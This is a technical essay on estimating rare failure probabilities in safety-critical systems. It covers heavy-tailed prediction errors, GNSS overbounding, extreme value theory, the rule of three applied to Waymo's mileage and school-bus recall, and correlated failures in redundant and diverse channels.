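The highD study is from 2021, and motion predictors have improved since. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used highD and other recordings of human drivers and automated vehicles, including Waymo's cars. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead and the standard deviation of that prediction, then divided each error by the predicted standard deviation. On average, errors beyond five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as frequent as the Gaussian model predicted. Two heavy-tailed distributions, Student's t and the Laplace, fitted much better but were still off by roughly a factor of ten.

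The factor of 71,000 probably overstates the effect of the tail's shape. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution has more than 4% of its values five or more standard deviations from the mean, but the curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to sideways movements at one intersection puts about 16% there. So the network's standard deviations must have been too small. This is a calibration error, and a wider Gaussian would remove part of the discrepancy.

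Chen and colleagues propose a power law instead. The probability that an error exceeds $s$ predicted standard deviations is

$$\delta(s) = \left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k},$$

with a positive scale $a$ and a negative exponent $k$ that they estimate from the data. They then simulated traffic with both models. With Gaussian errors, simulated human drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced around 70. With the power law, the rate was 3.1 per million miles. This agrees with reality to within chance, but the reported test statistics imply that it rests on only a handful of simulated crashes. The result is good evidence against the Gaussian that Chen and colleagues used and weaker evidence for the particular curve they put in its place.

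Heavy tails can come from mixing ordinary conditions with difficult ones, as in the example of the low sun. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that the errors of two trajectory predictors on three driving datasets fell into a low-risk and a high-risk group, with the high-risk group making up 5.9% to 42.3% of the total. The groups alternated over time, so a single variance for the whole drive would be too large in easy stretches and too small in hard ones.

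Training can make tails heavier as well. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, studied networks that locate points in an image, such as a person's joints or the corners of a runway. The usual loss for one such point is

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2c^2}\right),$$

where $r$ is the distance between the predicted and the true point and $c$ is a scale that depends on the object's size and on the kind of point. For large $r$ the loss is almost flat, so training has little incentive to correct a bad miss. An error of $4c$ affects the network about 450 times less than an error of $c$. Hidden joints and inconsistent labels add further large errors. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Student's t distribution matched the errors better than a Gaussian did.

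### A Gaussian that is too wide on purpose

Engineers of aircraft navigation systems have dealt with heavy-tailed errors for decades and still rely largely on Gaussian models. A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to several satellites, and each measurement contains errors from clocks, orbits, the atmosphere and signals reflected off nearby surfaces. For safety-critical uses, the receiver also computes a *protection level*, a bound that the position error may exceed only with a very small probability, known as the *integrity risk*. If the protection level exceeds the limit for a landing approach, the aircraft can't use the system for that approach.

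Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* that typical heavy-tailed satellite errors can look Gaussian in the centre but occur more often than a Gaussian predicts beyond two or three standard deviations. In one dimension, a $\delta$ of 0.01 corresponds to 2.6 standard deviations, so the Gaussian model starts to fail at about the same distance from the centre as it did for the highD drivers.

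The usual repair, which Bruce DeCleene introduced in 2000, replaces the true error distribution with a wider Gaussian. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the true error is at most $x$, and $F_o(x)$ the same probability for a Gaussian centred on zero. The Gaussian *overbounds* the error if

$$F_o(x) \ge F(x)\ \text{ for } x<0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_o(x) \le F(x)\ \text{ for } x\ge 0.$$

The Gaussian then has at least as much probability beyond any given distance from zero as the true distribution does. The engineer chooses the smallest standard deviation that satisfies both inequalities.

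The aircraft's position error is a weighted sum of the measurement errors, so the bound has to survive addition. DeCleene proved that it does if the errors are independent and each distribution is symmetric with a single peak. The protection level is then

$$PL = K\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\,\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the overbounding standard deviation of error $i$ and $s_i$ is its weight in the position. The multiplier $K$ comes from the normal curve and is 6.0 for an integrity risk of two in a billion.

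Overbounding the errors of the camera with the low sun, down to one in a billion on each side, requires a $\sigma$ of 1.78 metres instead of 0.5. This increases the margin for overestimates from 3 metres to 10.7. The wider curve also puts 40% of errors beyond 1.5 metres, when the true share is less than 0.3%. It is therefore a sound basis for a margin but would badly mislead an engineer who used it to describe everyday accuracy.

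A large protection level makes the system unavailable more often, so researchers look for tighter bounds. Near the centre, Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak and very heavy tails, and they switch to a Gaussian farther out. This reduced the average vertical protection level by 15% for symmetric errors in a simulation. For asymmetric errors in real data, the reduction was 47% compared with a standard Gaussian method.

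Engineers can relax some of the assumptions behind the guarantee. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni et al., 2025) drops the requirements of symmetry and a single peak by enlarging the protection level. For $K$ = 5, a 14% increase is enough for ten independent error sources, but a hundred sources need 84%.

Maliet and colleagues also explain that the inequalities can't hold everywhere if the true tail is heavier than Gaussian, because the tail of any Gaussian, however wide, eventually drops below the true one. Engineers therefore enforce the bound only out to a limit set by the integrity risk. An overbound built for a risk of one in ten million may fail at one in ten billion.

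Independence is harder to ensure. *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?*, a column in the satellite navigation trade magazine Inside GNSS, concludes that errors on different satellites are virtually never independent. The same patch of atmosphere can delay several signals, and the same building can reflect them. *Symmetric overbounding of correlated errors* extends the method to errors correlated over time, but the engineer must then know something about the correlation.

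The sample also has to represent the true distribution. *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff* (Blanch, Liu and Walter, 2021) explicitly assumes this. Its example uses twelve years of GPS satellite clock and orbit errors at 15-minute intervals, or about 420,000 readings per satellite at each location. But landing systems need bounds that hold down to probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, and even an event with a probability of $10^{-7}$ would probably not appear in 420,000 independent readings. Neighbouring readings are unlikely to be independent, which makes the effective sample size smaller still.

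Li and colleagues note that an overbound describes the worst error distribution when no hardware has failed. Hardware failures, such as a broken satellite clock, need separate monitoring.

Researchers have begun to apply protection levels to neural networks that locate a runway in camera images. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) derives protection levels for an aircraft's position, but using them in flight would require a limit on how often the network misplaces a point and evidence that its uncertainty estimates are calibrated. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) checks whether the points the network finds are consistent with one another. If the errors in all the points are perfectly correlated, the points can still be consistent, and the check cannot detect the fault.

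### Fitting only the largest errors

*Extreme value theory* starts from the observation that the many small errors in a sample may reveal little about the large ones. The analyst chooses a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve only to the errors above it. For a broad class of distributions, the excess over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follows a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

$$P(X > u+y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

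The scale $\beta$ measures how far errors typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ determines how heavy the tail is. A positive $\xi$ gives a power-law tail, zero gives an exponential one (as a limit of the formula), and a negative $\xi$ caps the size of errors. The generalized Pareto distribution is therefore more flexible than a Gaussian, whose tail has a fixed form. The same Inside GNSS column reports that a Gaussian centre with generalized Pareto tails fitted five years of satellite positioning errors much more closely than a single Gaussian bound, and gave lower protection levels.

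However, the answer depends strongly on $\xi$, which is hard to estimate. Suppose that 1% of the car's distance estimates are more than one metre too long, and that $\beta$ is 0.3 metres. With $\xi$ = 0, an overestimate of more than three metres occurs about once in 79,000 frames. With $\xi$ = 0.2 it occurs about once in 6,900 frames, and with $\xi$ = −0.1 about once in 5.9 million. A sample of 10,000 frames contains only about a hundred errors above the threshold, so the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, and an estimate of zero would be compatible with all three values. Raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer errors to fit.

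Road-safety researchers use the method to estimate crash rates from near misses. They record how close vehicles come to colliding, for instance in seconds before impact, and extrapolate to zero. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes recent applications to data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports earlier work whose estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed far less driving than conventional tests, but the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness and how they fitted the tail.

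The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more severe versions of the recorded near misses. A driver who falls asleep may crash without any near misses beforehand, and the estimate would leave out such crashes.

### Where the normal curve works well

Many uses of a Gaussian don't depend on its far tail. A system that combines a camera with radar, for example, must weight each sensor. If the sensors' errors are independent and unbiased, their variances determine the best weighted average, whatever the shape of the distributions. Klushyn and colleagues offer a Gaussian version of their method alongside the better-fitting t distribution because many later processing steps take a covariance matrix as input.

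Gaussians can also be useful for predicting how people move, at moderate confidence levels. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) found in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* that the usual training method tends to make predictors over- or underconfident. If errors really are Gaussian with the predicted covariance, their squared distances from the prediction, measured in standard deviations, follow a chi-squared distribution. Training the predictors so that these distances matched that distribution made their confidence levels considerably more reliable and improved a simulated robot's planning.

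For errors that add up many small independent effects, the central limit theorem still supports a normal curve near the centre. Engineers can check whether the curve is good enough for a particular $\delta$ if they have enough observations. In a million independent frames, a bound with a $\delta$ of $10^{-4}$ should fail about a hundred times, and several hundred failures would show that the model is wrong. With a $\delta$ of $10^{-9}$, the same frames would most likely contain no failures if the model were right, and quite possibly none if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

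## How much testing would support a very small failure probability?

A test without failures does put a limit on the failure probability. Suppose that each of $n$ independent trials fails with the same unknown probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The value of $p$ at which such a clean record would be a 5% fluke follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

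Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If $p$ were any larger, a clean record would be even less likely, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure probability. A hundred clean trials support a bound of 3%. A bound of one in a hundred million requires about 300 million clean trials, and one in a billion requires three billion. At ten frames a second, the distance-measuring car would need 83,000 hours to process three billion frames, even if successive frames were independent.

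Failures during the test raise the bound, to $4.7/n$ after one and $6.3/n$ after two. A system whose failure probability exactly equals the zero-failure bound has only a one in twenty chance of completing the test without a failure. For a 90% chance, the failure probability must be about 1/28 of that bound.

### A billion hours of flight software

Software fails when an input triggers a fault in its design, not because it wears out, so the randomness in its failures comes from the inputs. If the inputs arrive at random, the rule of three still applies, with hours of operation in place of trials.

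Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which allows roughly one such failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to test the software for three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

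Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993. They added that running several separately written versions of a program does not get around it, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently, and showing that takes just as much testing. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If every failure rate $\lambda$ is equally plausible at the start, then after $n$ hours without failure the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

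$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, n e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+t}.$$

For $t = n$ this is one half, so someone who knows nothing else about a program that has run for a year without failing should give it even odds of getting through the next year. Bloomfield and Rushby use this result to say that supporting a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Their figure is lower than 340,000 years because they require only even odds instead of 95% confidence.

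### Checking the figure of 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the same calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996, the unrounded "three", by $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ gives 274.9 million miles, which matches the paper's 275 million. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same mileage with a human rate of about one death per 100 million miles, but that rounded rate would require 300 million miles.

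A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance without a death. Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

The 275 million miles show only that a car with a perfect record is no worse than a human driver. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than people, a study would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

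### What Waymo's mileage can resolve

Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi operator, has almost covered the distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It also publishes its crash rates and how they differ from a human benchmark, which is enough to calculate approximate crash counts.

| Outcome in 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's count |
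|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 437 | 80 |
| Crash with a serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 |
| Death | 3 (national average) | not given separately |

The difference in injuries of any severity is far too large to be due to chance. So is the difference in serious crashes, even though there were only three. A count of three is compatible with a true average of up to 8.8 crashes, which would still be 85% below the benchmark. The count may rise, because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

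The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. By the rule of three, 67 million miles without a serious crash in Los Angeles limit the rate to 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Austin the limit is 0.14, just below the benchmark of 0.17. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles only limit the rate to 0.35, which is above the benchmark of 0.22, so Waymo's cars could be worse than human drivers there despite having had no serious crashes.

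The record does not settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the national average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in this distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the record would not quite show that they match that average. One death would raise the upper bound to 1.7 per 100 million miles. The national average is also a questionable comparison, because it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles. Inferring a low death rate from the low rate of serious injuries requires assuming that the two fall together.

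The outlook is better than it was in 2016, because the miles required depend heavily on how much safer the cars are. Suppose they cause 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, roughly the reduction seen for injuries. Then 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that their death rate is below the human average. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach that total in a year and a half. But Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or about 135 years at the same pace.

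Waymo has an interest in these figures, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, largely agrees with them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), close to the 82% that Waymo reports. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a peer-reviewed analysis of 56 million miles that found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

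These comparisons have limits that more miles of the same kind would not remove. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study included no freeway driving, which accounts for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so a collision exposes fewer people to injury. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but says it lacks the data to adjust for time of day, which also affects risk.

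### What the count assumes

The rule of three assumes that all the trials are drawn from one fixed distribution. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the work needed to meet this assumption for software. Engineers have to select the tests at random from the conditions of actual use and reproduce those conditions accurately. They also need a reliable way to tell whether each test succeeded. This is demanding even for a failure probability of one in a thousand, which requires only about 3,000 tests without a failure.

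The system must also stay the same. If a robotaxi operator changed its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at Waymo's recent pace. With no deaths, those miles would support a bound of 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the human average. Miles driven with earlier versions are still evidence, since most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. How relevant they are depends on what the update changed, which the mileage doesn't show. An update may well make the car safer. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-run safety, even if some of the repairs are imperfect. But after each update, engineers still have fewer miles from the version now on the road.

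Past miles are similarly weaker evidence when the cars move to a new city. The IIHS study found crash rates 76% below those of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so the change doesn't prove that the cars improved, but it does show how little can be learned from the first miles in a city. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow, and no number of miles in Phoenix would show how the cars handle an icy hill. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

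The assumption of independence can also be wrong, since cars running the same software may all fail for the same reason. The rule of three gives only the total distance needed to observe rare events. Placing a boundary around them takes even more data, projected from the highD recordings to be trillions of kilometres.

### Starting from a belief about the design

Aircraft software enters service without 340,000 years of testing because engineers have other evidence. They analyse the design, trace each requirement to the code and look for faults directly. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed, combines such evidence with a test record. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, which few engineers could defend. In the conservative version, engineers state one or two beliefs that they can defend,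 and the analysis uses the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

Suppose that the engineers are 95% confident that the software has no dangerous faults. Write $\theta$ = 0.95 for this belief, and let $\lambda$ be the failure rate if they are wrong. After $n$ hours without failure, the probability of a failure in the next $t$ hours is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\left(e^{-\lambda n}-e^{-\lambda(n+t)}\right)}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n}}.$$

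The engineers have said nothing about $\lambda$, so the method uses the value that makes the result largest. A very high rate would have shown up in the test, and a very low one would probably not cause a failure soon. For $t = 10n$, the worst rate is in between, at about one failure in $4n$ hours. A fault with this rate has a 78% chance of escaping the test and then a 91% chance of causing a failure in the next $10n$ hours. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a failure probability of 3.6%. Spreading the remaining 5% of belief over several rates can't make it larger. Without the prior belief, the formula $n/(n+t)$ would put the probability of failure at 91%.

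Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of result to say that, with 95% prior confidence, $n$ hours without failure make another $10n$ failure-free hours likely. They combine it with a step-by-step argument they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in total in its first year, which would call for 10,000 hours of testing. Ten copies of the system could complete those in six weeks. A first year without failures then supports confidence in the second, when more aircraft are flying. The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand. Early passengers face a higher estimated risk per hour than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

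Most of the reassurance comes from the prior belief. The engineers' 95% confidence limited the probability of failure to 5% before any testing, and the test lowered that limit only to 3.6%. Testing contributes more over shorter periods. The worst-case probability of failure is 1.3% for the next $n$ hours and 0.2% for the next $n/10$ hours. If the engineers were only 50% confident in the design, the worst case for the next $10n$ hours would be 40%.

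The method is therefore hardest to use for neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that justified confidence comes from thoroughly understanding how a system works, which they consider infeasible at present for machine learning, where developers arrive at a system's behaviour by experiment. A developer can still enter 95% into the formula, but the formula takes that number as given and is conservative only about everything else.

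### One estimate for each situation

A low overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate in rare conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate estimate for each driving situation, such as a rainy night or a clear day. Each success or failure updates only the estimate for the situation in which it occurred. If the system is unsure of the situation, it splits the observation, for example counting a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of one in dry weather. The overall estimate weights each situation's estimate by how often that situation occurs.

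Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects objects in pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes. They counted how many of the people in the pictures the network detected.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
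| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The pooled rate barely reflects the poor result in fog. Even if the network had missed all 22 people there, the pooled rate would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points. The estimate for fog is rough, since 22 independent observations are compatible with a detection rate between about 8% and 45%, but that whole range is well below 65%. Several of these people may have appeared in the same picture, which would make the range wider.

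Pooling also made the overall figure look too certain. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates instead, the average detection rate was the same, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times as large. The pooled calculation did not account for the sparse data in some situations or the uncertainty about how often each situation occurs.

Estimating the failure probability separately for each situation takes more data. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, produce 1,024 situations. Supporting a failure probability of one in a thousand in each would take about three million tests without a failure, and many of the situations are rare on the road. Where data are lacking, the estimate stays close to the value assumed before testing. For example, the data included only one truck on a foggy night, which the network missed. The method estimated the detection rate in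 those conditions at 33% and reported high uncertainty. That result is a good reason to test more trucks in fog, but it can't support a safety claim.

The method assumes the failure rate within each situation is constant. A miss counts the same whether the person is close to the car or far away and half hidden. Old observations count as much as new ones, even if the network's performance has drifted. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the overall estimate covers only the situations someone has listed, so it leaves out unmodelled causes.

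## Why does the same step fail when the uncertainty is epistemic?

The stack of 100 metal plates needed 34.6 units of spare room instead of 100 because some plates were too thick and others too thin, so their errors partly cancelled. Suppose instead that a worker sets the rollers with a gauge that reads slightly wrong, and nobody knows by how much or in which direction. If we ignore all other errors, every plate is off by the same amount $b$, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the error of the stack is

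$$S = X_1 + \dots + X_{100} = 100\,b.$$

If $b$ is 1, the stack is 100 units too tall, which is the worst case. Adding more plates doesn't help, because the average error of a thousand plates is still $b$.

### How little correlation it takes

A real factory would have both a shared offset and some scatter from plate to plate. Write $X_i = b + e_i$, where the scatter $e_i$ is independent for each plate. If the designer expresses the doubt about $b$ as a variance $\tau^2$, and the scatter has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a stack of $n$ plates is

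$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = n^2\tau^2 + n\sigma^2.$$

The shared part grows with the square of $n$, so in a tall stack it soon outweighs the scatter. The correlation between any two plates is $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, the shared fraction of the variance. If each plate's total variance is still 1/3, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{n}{3}\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big).$$

For a stack of 100 plates, the table gives a margin of six standard deviations, which corresponds to a probability of one in a billion under a normal curve.

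| Correlation between any two plates | Room needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 |
| 0.01 | 48.9 |
| 0.05 | 84.5 |
| 0.1 | 114 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, the probabilistic margin is 114, which is larger than the worst case of 100 that no stack can exceed if every plate is within tolerance. The two are equal at a correlation of about 0.074. The figure of 114 is not reliable either, because the central limit theorem does not apply to the shared part, $b$. A stack contains a hundred values of $e_i$ but only one value of $b$.

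A correlation of 0.1 is also easy to miss, because the thickness of one plate would explain only 1% of the variance of another. Plates made with the same gauge setting all contain the same $b$, so they look like independent plates with a slightly different average. Measuring a sample with an accurate instrument would reveal the offset, but measuring it with the gauge that set the rollers would give an average error near zero. Epistemic uncertainty can in principle be reduced, but only with evidence that doesn't contain the same mistake.

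### Two channels built on one design

Engineers often guard against failure by installing a second *channel*, another complete system that can do the same job. If each channel fails on one demand in a thousand and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. Now suppose the engineers are 99.9% sure that their design is perfect, and that an imperfect design would fail on every demand. A single channel then fails with probability 0.001. Two or even ten identical channels would all fail together with the same probability, because they share any flaw in the design.

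To put this generally, let $\theta$ be the design's unknown probability of failure, and suppose that the channels would fail independently if $\theta$ were known. The probability that both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta) \;\ge\; \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2.$$

Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives only the first term, which is correct only if the variance is zero, meaning the engineers know $\theta$ exactly. In the example, the first term is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000999.

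Having different teams write the two programs separately doesn't remove the variance. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagined a large population of programmers working from the same specification, and let $\theta(x)$ be the share whose program would fail on input $x$. The probability that two randomly chosen programs fail together is the square of the average failure probability plus the variance of $\theta(x)$ over the inputs. Their failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

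Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that one program in ten fails on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. The average failure probability is one in a thousand, but two programs chosen at random both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, a majority vote among several of them is more likely to fail on it than a single program is. In one well-known experiment, programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version was very reliable, but in a million tests several versions failed together much more often than expected.

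Separate teams still help, since one failure in 10,000 is better than one in a thousand. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, object to reading such experiments as evidence against diversity. The Airbus flight control computers use diverse software and have flown for a very long time, apparently with no critical failure where engineers had built in diversity. But it is hard to work out how much a particular system gains from it.

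Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to do this for a special kind of system, such as the protection system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Its main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code and had to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. Its hard-wired backup is simple enough that engineers might plausibly claim it has no design faults. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand and $p_B$ the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it has a design fault. If both numbers are known, the system fails with probability at most $p_A \times p_B$, even on the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main channel does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the backup has a design fault doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is.

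In practice nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$, and this is where dependence can return. An assessor who sees the main channel fail in testing may start to wonder whether the requirements were wrong, and the backup was built to meet the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby therefore reserve a probability $C$ for faults common to both channels. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates for the two channels, the system fails with probability at most

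$$C + (1-C)\,P_A\,P_B.$$

They suggest $10^{-5}$ for $C$. British assessors already impose similar "claim limits" and commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are both $10^{-3}$, the bound is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. $C$ makes up over 90% of it, so improving either channel further would hardly change the result.

### Risks that repeat and risks that don't

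The difference between random and epistemic uncertainty also affects how risk accumulates over time. Suppose that a pump has a 5% chance of breaking down in any month, independently of what happened before. Over 60 months the chance of at least one breakdown is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

Now suppose that the 5% is the engineers' doubt about the design. There is a 5% chance that the pump has a flaw that breaks it in the first month, and otherwise it never breaks. The chance of a breakdown over 60 months is still 5%, and if the pump survives the first month, the chance drops to zero.

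In a city with a thousand such pumps, an average of about 50 break down in the first month in either case. If the breakdowns are independent, the number is nearly always between 30 and 70, which a small repair crew could handle. If the pumps may share a flaw, there is a 95% chance that none break and a 5% chance that all thousand do. Treating this shared uncertainty as an independent monthly chance of failure for each pump therefore overstates the probability of seeing any failure. It also badly understates the probability of losing every pump at once, which is much worse for the city's water supply than scattered breakdowns.

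Most real doubts fall between these extremes. Suppose the monthly risk is either 1% or 9%, and the engineers consider both equally likely. The chance of a breakdown within 60 months is then about 72%. If the pump survives the first year, the lower rate becomes more plausible, and the estimated risk for the next month falls from 5% to 3.1%.

Failures can be nearly independent even when the uncertainty is epistemic. Engineers might know that a network misjudges about 1% of unfamiliar objects without knowing which ones. If every encounter involves a different object, one success is little evidence about the next, and the risk accumulates almost as if it were random. A random event can also cause many failures at once, as when a wet summer spoils the grain of a hundred suppliers. A rule that permits relaxation for statistical uncertainty but not for epistemic uncertainty is therefore only a rough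 guide to whether errors will cancel, although uncertainty about a design usually applies to every copy of it.

### One software release in 3,067 cars

In August 2025 Waymo released software that included a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo described one consequence in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The software could classify a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was extended.

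The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The feature that moves cars out of the way of priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only with the August release. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, so none of those miles had tested the feature in the August release.

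The shared software also let the regulator learn more from a single event. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it thought similar incidents were highly likely to have occurred already, partly because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. We can infer much less about other drivers when one human driver passes a school bus.

All the affected cars had the same defect, but it made them pass school buses only in certain traffic situations, which arose at random, much like the hard inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Shared software also has an advantage, since Waymo could update every affected car within two weeks, while retraining human drivers would take longer.

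According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, the regulator later opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

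At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Even an accurate estimate of the risk from the recalled fault would not have included this incident.

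### A small risk and a fallible argument

When an engineer calculates a failure probability of one in a billion, the calculation assumes that the model behind it is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examine what happens to the estimate when this assumption may be false. Let $X$ be a catastrophe and $\phi$ the probability that the argument behind the estimate is flawed. Write $p_{\text{sound}}$ for the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ for its probability if the argument is flawed. Weighting the two cases gives

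$$P(X) = (1-\phi)\,p_{\text{sound}} + \phi\,p_{\text{flawed}}.$$

A risk report supplies only $p_{\text{sound}}$. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion, that readers are 99.9% confident in the argument, and that the catastrophe would have a probability of one in a thousand if the argument were flawed. Then

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The probability of the catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The discrepancy is even larger for the distance-measuring car. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its camera bracket has sagged, and a sagging bracket produces a three-metre overestimate in more than a quarter of frames, the overall probability of such an error is more than 250,000 times the one in a billion calculated from the Gaussian model.

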